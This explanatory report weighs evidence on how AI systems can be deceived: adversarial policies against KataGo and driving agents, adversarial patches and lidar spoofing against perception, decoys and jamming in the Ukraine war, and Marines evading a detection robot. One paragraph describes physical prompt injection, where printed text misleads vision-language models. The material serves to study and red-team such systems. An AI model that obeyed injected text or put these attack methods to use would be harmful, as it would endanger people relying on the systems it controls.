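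An attacker may not need to take part in the contest. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained neutral agents that shared an environment with the victims but did not interact with them directly. The neutral agents reduced the victims' win rates by 87% to 96% on four maps of the strategy game StarCraft II, and by 80% and 40% in two driving simulations. The effect grew with the number of neutral agents and the difficulty of the victims' task. All the other agents had fixed policies, so their reactions were easier to learn than those of people or adaptive software.

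### Why self-play leaves gaps

In self-play, an agent trains against copies of itself, so it can learn from any weakness that a copy exploits. Idealised versions of self-play converge to a Nash equilibrium, which no opponent can exploit in a two-player zero-sum game. Real training stops long before that point in a game like Go, which has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, so exploitable weaknesses can remain.

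An agent's progress against copies of itself can also be misleading. A rock-paper-scissors program that always learns the best reply to its previous version will go from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Each version beats the last one every time, so the program appears to improve constantly, but it remains as exploitable as when it started.

Some researchers had argued that strategies in games like Go form a clearer ranking as players improve, which would make such cycles rare among strong programs. The attack on KataGo is a reason not to rely on that argument, because the attacker plays Go poorly yet beats an extremely strong program.

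Self-play also determines which situations come up in training. Tseng and colleagues suggest that playing an identical opponent discourages exploration, so the program can learn to judge whether stones are safe in a way that works in its own games but fails on rings of stones. Their vision transformer was vulnerable too, so the convolutional design is an unlikely cause and self-play a more likely one. But they didn't train a strong Go program without self-play, so this remains a hypothesis. Like Wang and colleagues, they point to alternatives used in poker, StarCraft and Stratego, such as training against a varied population of opponents.

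Self-play can't be the only cause in any case. Simulated cars that learned to drive without it have similar weaknesses.

### Tests on simulated vehicles and air combat

Sharif and Marijan (2021), in *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Improving the Robustness of Multi-agent Autonomous Driving*, trained two cars to cross a junction in a driving simulator, then added a third car with an adversarial policy. On a scale from 0 to 1, the rate of collision with other cars rose from 0 to 0.55 for the first car and from 0 to 0.40 for the second. The rate of driving off course rose from 0.09 to 0.91 for the first and from 0.28 to 0.97 for the second. The most disruptive attacker was rewarded only for driving off course itself, not for collisions.

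After retraining with this attacker, the two cars' collision rates fell to 0.08 and 0.07. But Sharif and Marijan didn't train a new attacker against the retrained cars, which is the test the Go defences failed. They also tested only one junction, for 50 episodes. They had no comparison with a normal third driver, so some of the original collisions may have happened simply because there was another car on the road.

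Public research on air combat has mostly tested agents against ordinary opponents. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes an agent that beat a graduate of the US Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course 5–0 in simulation. This is good evidence of skill, but KataGo could also beat human experts. In *Reinforcement Learning Based Self-play and State Stacking Techniques for Noisy Air Combat* (2023), an agent trained through self-play won 726 of 1,000 simulated fights against an agent trained without it, and lost 99. Neither test included an opponent trained to find the agent's mistakes.

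*Interpretable DRL-based Maneuver Decision of UCAV Dogfight* (2024) tests a simulated drone against eight opponent strategies it had not met in training. The drone did well overall, but its performance "dramatically declined" in some conditions. It also seems to have learned to exploit a safety feature, a height-protection rule built into some of its opponents, through ordinary training against a fixed opponent. Nobody had set out to build an attacker.

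Two other tests have some military relevance. In *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control* (2024), researchers altered the inputs to an agent commanding one side in a StarCraft II wargame, causing it to make worse decisions and eventually lose. This attack differs from an adversarial policy because it normally requires access to the agent's data. *The MAL Simulator* (2026) reports that automated defenders of a simulated computer network all did significantly worse against an unfamiliar attacker trained by reinforcement learning.

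### Do the results carry over to weapons?

The experiments give good reason to doubt the common inference that a system which beats strong opponents must be hard to exploit. KataGo was far better than any human and had trained to play against an opponent, and its attackers could only make legal moves. Tseng and colleagues chose Go partly because these conditions should favour the defender, but the defences still failed. An autonomous weapon has to handle many more situations, involving weather, terrain, civilians and an enemy who is not bound by the rules of a game.

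These studies are weaker evidence that an enemy could find the weakness, because the attackers had unlimited access to the victim agents. Armed forces try to deny an enemy that access. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) notes that even developers of air-combat agents find data from real aircraft scarce, costly and often classified. An enemy could build a simulator but would still have to guess the victim's policy.

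The exact rules of games simplify the defender's task, but they also help the attacker. A stone goes exactly where the player puts it, and the training game is identical to the real one. An attack that depends on precise body positions, like the one on the simulated runner, might fail with noisy sensors or imperfect movement. The ring strategy was more robust, since a person could carry it out against several programs. That kind of weakness would be more useful to an enemy, but these experiments don't show how common it is in physical machines.

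Most weapons today don't choose their actions with policies learned through self-play. The results on adversarial policies therefore apply more directly to the trained agents that air-combat researchers are developing than to a missile that follows hand-written rules, although fixed rules can be exploitable too.

Unlike an enemy, the owner of a system has its exact policy and can run as many simulated contests as the budget allows, so the owner can train attackers against the system before fielding it. The Go results suggest that the owner should train new attackers after every repair, because a system that beats all the old ones may still lose to a new one.

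## How well does deceiving machine perception work outside the laboratory?

An opponent can also mislead a machine by interfering with what it perceives before it chooses an action. Researchers have done this in laboratories for more than a decade, but field tests have given mixed results. Printed patterns have mostly failed against distant cameras and unfamiliar models. But a laser aimed at a sensor hid a pedestrian from detection software on a car travelling at 60 km/h.

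### Why a classifier can be confidently wrong

A person recognises a turtle by its shell, head and legs, but an image classifier computes a score from thousands of pixel values, using any pattern that helped in training.

A very simple classifier might choose between "turtle" and "rifle" by multiplying each of a photograph's 10,000 pixel values, which run from 0 to 1, by a weight and adding up the results. A positive total means "turtle", and the classifier's confidence in that answer is 1/(1 + e^(−total)). A total of 5 therefore gives 99.3% confidence.

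Suppose every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1, and someone changes each pixel by 0.01 in whichever direction lowers the total. The total falls by 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10, from 5 to −5, and the classifier labels the turtle a rifle with 99.3% confidence. A person would hardly notice the change to the picture. The confidence figure depends only on how far the total is from zero, so it does not indicate that anything is odd about the picture.

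Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, typically moving the total by only about 0.1. So ordinary noise rarely causes this error, and an attacker must know or estimate the weights to cause it. Real networks are much more complicated, but similar reasoning applies to small changes to their inputs.

An opponent in the physical world can't adjust every pixel but may be able to change a few of them a lot. In this example, a pattern covering 4% of the picture has the same effect if it changes those pixels by 0.25, since 400 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 10. Such a pattern, called a patch, has to keep working after printing, in changing light and from different viewpoints.

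### Early demonstrations

In 2018, Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed the turtle that Danks cites, with a surface pattern designed to fool a classifier. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues cite it as a famous example of the problem in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a study for the US research organisation RAND.

*Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) lists several other physical attacks. One team attacked face recognition with printed eyeglass frames. Another put printed patterns on road signs and tested them from various distances and angles, and a third hid a person from a detector with a printed patch. Later teams put patterns on clothing, and one modelled how the cloth would deform.

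These experiments showed that a deceptive pattern could still fool a model after being printed and photographed, but the models were mostly ones the researchers had chosen. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system, a car's sign recognition.

### RAND's attempt to hide a Jeep

Zhang and colleagues studied whether an enemy could hide a valuable object from US military AI. In their scenario, software searches camera images, radar images and intercepted communications, and people check what it finds. They left the study of decoys for later work.

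For the camera test, researchers drove a Jeep around a remote property while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet. They designed patches with full knowledge of three detection models, which is the best case for an attacker. Patches added digitally to images reduced detection almost to zero. Printed patches interfered with detection when the drone was at about 100 feet, but stopped working higher up because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern.

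Surveillance aircraft fly much higher than that. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a useful patch might have to be the size of a football field, which would rule out hiding anything that moves.

They also argue that even a patch with a 99% success rate wouldn't hide a vehicle for long. At 30 frames a second, the software would detect the vehicle once every 100 frames on average, or every 3.3 seconds. This assumes that errors in different frames are independent, but they are probably correlated because consecutive frames show nearly the same scene. If so, the vehicle could stay hidden for much longer at a time.

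In simulated radar images, reflectors on vehicles lowered a model's detection score from 57 to 32 out of 100. Retraining the model on images with reflectors raised its score to 56. Reflectors also show up as bright spots, which could draw attention to the vehicle.

The evidence that ordinary methods can work better than adversarial attacks comes mainly from research on speech. A program that identifies speakers was right 82% of the time on unaltered recordings and 70% after an adversarial attack. Adding static reduced its accuracy to 56%, and lowering the sampling rate reduced it to 32%. Neither method requires knowledge of the program. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the adversarial attack came from research on transcription software, not speaker identification. That attack also stopped working when the researchers sent the recording by radio.

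RAND concludes that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the Department of Defense than academic research implies. They require a lot of knowledge and are hard to carry out, and ordinary concealment is often cheaper and more effective.

### Distance, angle and weather

Each pixel in a camera image records the average colour of everything within it. From far enough away, each pixel covers several of a patch's colours, so the pattern disappears, though the vehicle carrying the patch may still be recognisable.

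Shrestha and colleagues used simulated overhead images to test a patch meant to deceive a model that marks which pixels belong to vehicles. The patch succeeded in 69% of cases from heights of 19 to 30 metres, but in only 4% from 50 to 63 metres. It succeeded in 29% of cases when the camera was within 10 degrees of directly overhead, and in none beyond 60 degrees.

After a simulation in which 12% of attempts succeeded, Shrestha and colleagues put printed decals on die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from distances equivalent to the simulated heights. All 21 attempts failed. But if the true success rate were 12%, there would still be about a 7% chance of 21 failures in a row. The researchers warn against treating this result as a limit for full-size vehicles outdoors.

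Woo and Lee (2026) tested full-size cars in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, filming them from about 40 metres above a side street and 60 metres above a car park. They had full knowledge of the detector, an older model called YOLOv3. In the street, patches on the cars reduced its confidence to between 20% and 34% of the normal level. In the car park, they reduced it to 21% in shade, but only to 51% and 75% in two tests in the sun. A different arrangement of patches, which had reduced confidence the most in digital tests, did worse in the street.

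Some of the apparent success comes from covering part of the vehicle rather than from the pattern. In Woo and Lee's digital tests, a designed patch on the car lowered the detector's accuracy score from 56 to 6, but a random patch lowered it to 20. Shrestha and colleagues found that placing an object the size of the patch on the vehicle accounted for half to nine-tenths of their raw success rate against detectors. Covering part of a car is ordinary concealment, so these results support RAND's argument.

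Weather can have a similar effect. Woo and Lee simulated rain, fog, snow and changes in light, and the detector's score fell from 56 to 34 even without a patch. They didn't test patches in actual bad weather.

### What the attacker knows about the model

An attacker who doesn't have the target model can design a pattern against a substitute and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target. Transfer worked well in a small digital experiment by Zhang and colleagues. Their classifier was right on 73% of normal images. An attack designed with complete knowledge of the classifier reduced its accuracy to 8%, and one designed with a different model and different training data reduced it to 18%. But the attacker could alter every pixel, which no one can do to a real scene.

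Transfer was much less reliable on real cars. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the 2025 NDSS security conference, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether three published methods could hide traffic signs from four car models made by popular brands. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, and the researchers designed each attack with two different substitute models. They tried each of the 30 resulting combinations three times.

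The attack failed every time in 28 of the 30 combinations. The overall success rate was 6.67%, whereas the original papers reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between models.

The other two combinations, which both hid a stop sign from the same car, worked all three times. Their methods had original transfer rates of only 18.9% and 46.1%, while the method with the highest original rate, 89.8%, never worked. So the laboratory results didn't predict which method would do best on a real car.

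### Memory and tracking

One reason for the failures may be that cars keep signs in memory. Wang and colleagues showed each car a sign for one to three seconds and then hid it. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory a minute later.

To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work every time the car has a chance to recognise it. A fake sign only has to work once. Suppose there are m chances, and the attack succeeds at each one independently with probability x. The probabilities of overall success are:

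- Hiding a real sign: xᵐ
- Showing a fake sign: 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

If x is 50% and m is 5, hiding a sign works 3% of the time and showing a fake one works 97% of the time. When Wang and colleagues applied a version of this calculation to attacks designed with full knowledge of the model, one method's success rate fell from 57% to 7% and another's from 87% to 45%.

Memory can't be the whole explanation, because both successful attacks were on a car that remembered signs and every attack failed on the one car that didn't. The cars' recognition models probably also differ in how vulnerable they are.

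The tests also took place at 5 mph, in a rooftop car park on sunny afternoons. A car takes about 13 seconds to cover 30 metres at that speed and less than 3 seconds at 25 mph, so the slower car has about five times as many chances to recognise the sign. If an attack has an 80% chance of working in each second, the formula gives a 5% chance of hiding the sign at 5 mph and a 55% chance at 25 mph. The low speed may have made the attacks look weaker than they would be in normal traffic.

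### Attacking the sensor directly

A lidar sensor measures distance by timing the reflections of its own laser pulses. An attacker can shine another laser at the sensor to add false measurements or remove real ones. This is closer to jamming and spoofing than to an adversarial example, because it corrupts the measurements before they reach a classifier.

Earlier tests had involved vehicles moving at 5 km/h or less, and attackers no more than 15 metres away. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, also presented at NDSS in 2025, describes attacks by Sato, Suzuki and colleagues on a car approaching at up to 60 km/h, starting from about 110 metres. At 60 km/h, they hid a pedestrian from the detection software at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away, which they give as the braking distance at that speed, not counting the driver's reaction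 time. Higher speeds didn't noticeably weaken the attack.

They also tested a sensor that marks its pulses so that it can recognise their reflections. At 60 km/h, the attack on this sensor always succeeded beyond 40 metres, but only 50% of the time between 20 and 30 metres. In that range the software missed the pedestrian about half the time even without an attack, so the attack had no apparent effect there.

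In these tests, a person drove the car on a straight, flat private road. In a separate test at no more than 5 km/h, a vehicle running open-source self-driving software failed to detect an inflatable car and drove into it. Sato and colleagues acknowledge that commercial robotaxis may have their own countermeasures, and they think software could learn to recognise the unusual measurements their attack produces.

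### Does it help to combine sensors?

RAND recommends combining different kinds of sensors, since a printed pattern that fools a camera won't fool a radar. How much this helps depends on how the software combines their outputs.

Suppose a vehicle has a camera, a radar and a lidar. Each sensor misses a real object 10% of the time and reports a false one 5% of the time, and their errors are independent. The table compares three rules, with and without an attacker who can make the camera miss a real object or report a false one:

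| Rule for reporting an object | Misses a real object | Misses it under attack | Reports a false object | Reports it under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least two sensors agree | 2.8% | 19% | 0.7% | 9.8% |
| Any one sensor is enough | 0.1% | 1% | 14.3% | 100% |
| Trust the camera | 10% | 100% | 5% | 100% |

If a system reports anything that any one of its sensors detects, hiding from it is very difficult, but decoys are very effective. A system that always trusts one particular sensor gets no protection from the others.

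Some systems with several sensors depend heavily on one of them. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) used recorded driving data to test five research systems that combine camera and radar, altering either the images or the radar readings. Altering the images severely reduced performance, while altering the radar readings had much less effect, because the systems relied mainly on the detailed camera images. Most of the alterations were forms of blurring, so a dirty lens might cause similar problems without any attacker.

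Lidar can dominate in the same way. *SoK* (2025), a survey of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, lists this dominance as one of the conditions for a lidar attack to end in a collision. Sato and colleagues consider combining sensors "far from being sufficient as a defense", partly because highly automated vehicles rely so heavily on lidar.

Different sensors can also fail on the same object. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle with cameras, radar and lidar killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to Zhang and colleagues, two of the three sensor systems failed to detect the pedestrian correctly, so a majority vote among them would have failed too. The software reclassified the pedestrian at least six times in 5.6 seconds and discarded the earlier track each time, so it didn't have enough history to predict that the pedestrian would cross the vehicle's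 path.

### Models that can read

Printed text placed in a scene can also mislead vision-language models, which can answer questions about images. Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) misled ten such models this way in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*. Their attacks succeeded 70% to 98% of the time in simulation. With a camera on a real ground vehicle, they succeeded more than 80% of the time, even when distance and lighting changed. The researchers had no access to the models' internals and didn't know what users would ask.

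Text may avoid some of the problems of patches, although people nearby can read it. Large writing is legible from many distances and angles, and the attack doesn't depend on the peculiarities of one model's weights because all these models have learned to read.

Attacks that use patterns instead of words face more obstacles. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that an attack on a driving model must keep working across video frames, affect the model's reasoning as well as its perception, and transfer between models with different designs. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) reports that a patch made a real robot fail in every trial, although the attackers had no access to the model controlling it. It also explains that physical attacks are generally harder than simulated ones because, for example, real scenes have more clutter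 and motion blur, and the smoothing of a robot's movements can partly correct a bad decision.

Since weapons rarely carry such models, these results matter more for decision-support systems that use them to interpret images.

### Does academic work exaggerate the danger or understate it?

Published success rates may be exaggerated, because they tend to fall when someone other than the inventors tests an attack in realistic conditions, most clearly in the traffic-sign results. Zhang and colleagues also failed to reproduce some published attacks and suspect that the original papers cherry-picked their examples. Studies that don't compare a designed patch with a plain object of the same size can exaggerate the effect further.

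The 6.67% figure is an average over 30 combinations, so it understates what an opponent who owned the vulnerable car could achieve. That opponent could test all the methods and use one that worked every time. An opponent without a car to test would have to guess, so the average is a better guide to their chances.

Field testing is also slow and expensive, which limits what researchers can rule out. Three failures in three attempts are consistent with a true success rate as high as 63%, so the result for any one combination is weak evidence. The 84 failures across 28 combinations are much stronger evidence. The methods Wang and colleagues tested date from 2018 to 2022. Newer attacks may work better, though newer recognition models may also be harder to fool.

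Shared commercial models could make the danger greater than these tests suggest. If a military system uses a model that anyone can buy or download, an opponent can test attacks on a copy, and a successful attack could make every system built on that model fail in the same way. Other cars with the same software as the vulnerable car probably share its weakness, but these studies didn't test a military system built on a commercial model.

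The evidence that these attacks' effectiveness has been exaggerated is strongest when an attacker without access to the model tries to hide a moving vehicle from a distant aircraft. It is much weaker at short range or when the attacker can target the sensor directly. A small drone may come close enough for its camera to resolve a patch, which removes RAND's main objection. But if the drone has already detected the vehicle from farther away and tracks it properly, the patch may come into view too late to hide the vehicle.

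## What has happened in war and in exercises?

Armed forces have often fooled people and conventional sensors such as radars, but there is very little public evidence of anyone deliberately fooling a learned model in combat. A researcher who fools a model in a laboratory can check what it received and how it responded. In a war, the public usually has only a video clip, a wreck or an official's statement, none of which shows why a machine went wrong. So it helps to ask of each case whether the deception fooled a person, a conventional sensor or a learned model.

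Maurin (2026) gives an example of the first kind in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*. In January 2025, while serving in a command post at Pokrovsk in eastern Ukraine, Maurin faked a radio call from a trench. The Ukrainians knew that Russian troops were listening, but not who held the trench. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed people coming out of a bunker there to check, which revealed that Russia had already taken the trench.

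Maurin argues that armies should also try to deceive the software that sorts sensor data, but calls the effect on automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result". This admission is more credible because Maurin founded a company that makes decoys and would benefit from claiming more.

### How autonomous are the drones?

*The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (June 2025), by the Institute for the Study of War, a US think tank, found that neither Russia nor Ukraine was using AI drones at scale. Drones with machine vision could follow a target after losing their radio link, but a person normally had to choose the target first. One Ukrainian manufacturer called the technology "raw" and said that the cameras on small attack drones couldn't recognise targets 500 metres away. Both armies were instead expanding their use of fibre-optic drones, which an operator steers through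 a long cable.

A new type of Russian drone may already have been an exception. ISW cited reports that Russia was launching 30 to 50 of them a day, in test groups of two to six, and that they selected their own targets and needed no approval to strike.

Drones have since become the main weapon of the war. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, put their share of battlefield strikes at 95% (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). But many still depend on a person throughout the flight, including the fibre-optic drones that make up 70% of those Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth (Vivdych, 2026, *20% to 70%*).

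Software that guides a drone over the last stretch has also spread. Trench Art, a site that covers the war, says its widespread adoption has largely solved the problem of jamming for Ukrainian drone crews. That seems too strong, because crews would then have less reason to rely on cables. In Martyshchenko's *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*, a Radio Svoboda report from October 2026, a user says the AI can detect a target a kilometre away that the person may not see at all. This is twice the distance at which the manufacturer said cameras failed in 2025, but it is one enthusiastic user's impression, not a test.

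The Ukrainian news agency UNN concluded in *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026) that AI could not fully replace the operator. Kakissis (2026) reports in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* that President Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

The human role varies widely among long-range drones. Some Russian drones over Kyiv now have a live pilot. *'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026) describes how they pass radio signals from one aircraft to the next so that a distant operator can watch the video and steer. Others may need no operator. *Ukraine Drone Brief* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) reports that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets themselves, using cheap, widely available components.

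The differences determine what an opponent can disrupt:

| Type of drone | Who chooses the target | What guides the final approach | What jamming can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fibre-optic | Operator | Operator | Nothing, as there is no radio link |
| Machine-vision lock | Operator | Software | Cut the link before the lock |
| Long-range, satellite navigation | Planner, before launch | Software | Disrupt navigation |
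| Long-range, relayed radio | Operator | Operator | Cut the link |
| Long-range, autonomous guidance | Software | Software | Little, if the drone also navigates by camera |

Even a drone in the last row depends on choices people made earlier. Amir (2026) reports in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that a Swedish drone picked its own target and bombed it, but relied on a map drawn by a person. The map is another part of the system that could be wrong or out of date.

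### Decoys from Kosovo to Kyiv

The best-known modern case of battlefield decoys is the 1999 Kosovo war, which involved no learned models. NATO aircraft bombed Yugoslav forces for 78 days, and Yugoslav troops in Kosovo set out dummy tanks and guns. Newsweek reported in May 2000 that US officials had claimed to have destroyed about 120 tanks, 220 armoured personnel carriers and 450 artillery pieces. A US Air Force team that searched the ground afterwards could verify only 14 tanks, 18 carriers and 20 artillery pieces. NATO's own review put the number of tanks at 93.

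Decoys explain only part of the gap. Pilots sometimes reported the same vehicle twice. The Yugoslav army could also have removed damaged vehicles before the investigators arrived, so the lowest figures may be too low. Still, the dummies fooled aircrew looking from high altitude, through conventional cameras or with their own eyes. Kosovo remains a useful benchmark because investigators could compare the claims with what was on the ground.

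Russia's decoys are mainly meant to deceive radar. Maurin writes that since 2024, Russian attacks have included foam Gerbera drones and wooden Parodiya drones, which look enough like an armed Shahed on radar for defenders to treat them as threats. There is little doubt that these decoys exist, since Ukrinform's *«Шахед», «Гербера» і «Пародія»* (2026) reports that the Ukrainian military displayed downed Russian drones in Kyiv in June 2026.

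Decoys' share of attacks is less certain. Maurin cites media reports of 50%, but also links to a report in which Yurii Ihnat, a Ukrainian Air Force spokesman, gives about 40%. The share evidently varies from night to night. According to Air Force figures in *Russian attacks kill 10, injure 107, across Ukraine over past day* (Rannou, 2026), Russia launched 77 drones overnight on 2 December 2026, 52 of them jet-powered. If none of the jets was a decoy, at most 25 of the 77 drones were decoys, or about a third.

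Decoys can succeed even if no extra bombs get through, because they use up interceptors. Maurin puts the price of a decoy below $10,000, while a Western surface-to-air missile costs from several hundred thousand dollars to several million. A defender who fires a $500,000 missile at a $10,000 decoy spends 50 times as much as the attacker. A defender who uses a $2,500 interceptor drone spends a quarter as much as the attacker, or the same amount if three drones miss and the fourth hits.

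That advantage depends on whether the interceptor can catch its target. Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi (2026) estimate in *A war of drones* that Russia launched about 350 jet-powered drones in June 2026 and 1,500 in July, and that the share of drones Ukraine shot down fell over the same period.

Decoys also make interception figures hard to interpret, because the totals that Harasym and colleagues chart include decoys. Suppose that half of 100 drones are decoys and the defender shoots down 80. Those 80 could include all 50 armed drones, or only 30 if the rest were decoys. An interception rate of 80% could therefore mean that the defender stopped anywhere from 60% to 100% of the armed drones.

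*Built as a cheap Shahed lookalike, Russia's Gerbera now flies* (Zoria, 2026) reports that photographs from a Ukrainian Telegram channel show a larger version of the Gerbera with a 10-kilogram warhead. Once some Gerberas carry explosives, a defender can no longer safely ignore a drone just because it has been correctly identified as a Gerbera.

This is good evidence that decoys fool radar and the crews who rely on it, but it doesn't show whether they also fool software that classifies radar tracks. Maurin hypothesizes that a model trained on confirmed examples would learn to label a known decoy, but that the decoy might still take up some of the model's capacity.

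Other conventional sensors have weaknesses too. *Silent final approach may let Russian jet drones slip past* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that ISW thinks a quiet final approach may help Russian jet drones get past some of Ukraine's acoustic sensors. Ukrainian military chat groups had attributed the quiet to an extra electric motor, but a presidential adviser said no such motor exists, which suggests that soldiers at war can notice a real effect and still be wrong about its cause.

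### What jamming does to a guided weapon

The effects of jamming are easier to measure. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, told Congress in 2024 that Excalibur, a satellite-guided artillery shell, was 70% effective when Ukraine first used it but only 6% effective after Russia adapted. The shell doesn't choose its target, so this was a failure of a conventional receiver.

During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, the maritime data company Windward reported that interference was disrupting satellite navigation outside the battlefield, on nearly a thousand ships a day around the Gulf. Two tankers collided near the Strait of Hormuz that month. Many people linked the collision to the jamming, but the United Arab Emirates attributed it to a navigational misjudgement by one of the ships.

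Weapon designers have responded by making weapons less dependent on outside signals. Murdoch (2026) reports in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation* that Russia's Geran drones, its version of the Shahed, can now navigate by comparing the ground with stored images. This makes satellite jamming less useful, but the drone depends more on its own software.

The attack on Kyiv on 2 December 2026 may show what can happen when drones are jammed. Twenty-nine jet-powered drones attacked the city and its suburbs, killing nine people and damaging four apartment buildings, the National Opera House and the German Embassy, according to NV's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026). Serhii Beskrestnov, who advises the Ukrainian president on defence technology, said that one jamming system blocked the drones' satellite navigation and another disrupted their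 radio control. The drones then had to choose targets with their onboard systems, and they hit the city essentially at random.

If Beskrestnov is right, jamming reliably changed how an autonomous weapon behaved but didn't protect the people below. He said that a Shahed that loses remote guidance normally searches for a target until it runs out of fuel, but that Russia used a different algorithm that day. He added that jamming can't bring down a Shahed or direct it to a particular area.

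His explanation is plausible, but he seems to have inferred it from where the drones struck. Rob Lee, a military analyst, instead attributes the more frequent strikes on central Kyiv to a change in Russian tactics and a greater willingness to take risks (Skuratov, 2026, *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей*, summarising a Financial Times report). Some of the drones could also have had human pilots. In September Russia released footage of an operator steering a drone into a Kyiv business centre despite the city's jamming, while a second drone relayed the signal.

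More than one of these explanations could be true, and press coverage doesn't establish which are. UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones* supports the same account but relies on the same statement by Beskrestnov. There is strong evidence that jamming defeats receivers and radio links, but nobody has shown that Ukraine deceived the drones' target-recognition software. The software may have selected targets badly on its own.

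### Has anyone fooled a learned model in combat?

The closest public case may have involved no deception. Footage published in January 2024 showed a Russian Lancet-3 drone lock onto an armoured vehicle, then turn away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. ISW lists this among reported glitches in the drone's automatic targeting. A learned model may have confused the debris with the vehicle, but Western experts questioned how automated the Lancet was. There is also no sign that Ukrainian troops caused the error or could have reproduced it.

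In 2023 satellite images showed car tyres covering parts of some Russian bombers. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that tyres on the wings make it hard for many computer-vision models to recognise a plane. Her explanation fits the laboratory research, but she didn't cite a case of a weapon missing a bomber because of the tyres. Other observers thought the tyres were perhaps meant to protect against small explosives or disguise the aircraft's heat.

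Ukraine's drone attack on Russian airfields in June 2025 did not settle whether tyres on an aircraft would fool a model. Video showed drones reaching bombers that had tyres on them, so the tyres had not made the aircraft safe. But Ukraine said that people flew the drones remotely, with software as a backup, and a human pilot can recognise a bomber with tyres on it.

The evidence for dummy soldiers is weaker still. *Russia 'uses dummy soldiers' to fool Ukrainian drones* (Miller, 2026) reported in November 2026 that Russia had put mannequins in trenches. The headline refers to Ukrainian drones, but the summary refers to "Russian AI systems" that could mistake a mannequin for a soldier, so it is unclear whose software is supposed to be at risk. Either way, "could" describes only a possibility. A mannequin might also fool a human pilot watching a poor video feed, which is more likely because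 most small drones have a human pilot.

### The Marines and the detection robot

The clearest public case of people outwitting a learned model comes from a test that Paul Scharre describes in his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) was developing a robot that could detect people. For six days, engineers improved its software while a group of US Marines walked around in front of it. On the seventh day, the engineers challenged the Marines to approach and touch the robot without being detected.

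All eight Marines avoided detection. Some moved in ways no one had during the training, and others covered themselves with ordinary objects. A human guard would probably have noticed any of them at once. The robot had learned to recognize walking Marines, so it worked for the first six days but failed on the seventh, when they changed how they moved or looked.

Jules Hurst gives another example of distributional shift in a collection from the Modern War Institute at West Point. An image classifier easily recognised vehicles on the road but made startling errors when they were flipped over. An algorithm also can't detect its own mistakes, whereas a human guard who let one disguised Marine past would be more suspicious of the next.

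The test is stronger evidence than the wartime cases because everyone knew what the robot was meant to do and could see that it failed. It also shows that people can find such weaknesses without knowing about machine learning. But the test was small and is known mainly from a second-hand account. Eight successes in a row are consistent with a robot that would detect up to about 31% of such approaches, and the uncertainty is greater if the Marines copied one another's ideas.

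The robot was also a prototype that had been exposed to only a few people over a few days. A current detector trained on millions of varied images would be harder to fool in the same ways. Its owner could check this at little cost by repeating the test with people who have a strong incentive to win and no instructions on how to do it.

### Why is public proof scarce?

A video may show a drone hitting the wrong object, but the strike can have many causes, including jamming, damage, pilot error and a mistake by a model. An investigator would normally need the drone's software or its records of what it detected to identify the cause. The owner keeps these secret, and the explosion may destroy the only copy the other side could recover.

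Publishers also choose which clips to release. Suppose a drone normally misses 30% of the time, but misses in 10 of 20 attacks on a position with decoys. At its usual miss rate, it would miss at least 10 times out of 20 only about 5% of the time, so a complete record of the attacks would be fairly good evidence that something had changed. But anyone with footage of several hundred attacks could find 10 misses to publish, whether or not the decoys had worked.

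Secrecy also makes the most effective deceptions the least likely to become public. An army that finds a reliable way to fool an enemy's model has good reason to keep quiet, because publicity would help the enemy fix the model. The enemy won't want to advertise the weakness either. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore only weak evidence that such deceptions don't happen. RAND's failure to hide a Jeep from a distant drone is better evidence that some methods don't work, because its researchers published their failures as well as their successes.

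Even civilian footage of damage can have military value. Ivan Luzghin, a Ukrainian analyst whose work Kryzhanivska summarises, argues that Russia is using daytime attacks on Kyiv to calibrate its drones' guidance, and collects civilian videos to see where the drones hit. If so, Ukraine has reason to restrict such footage, which outsiders would need to check Ukraine's claims.

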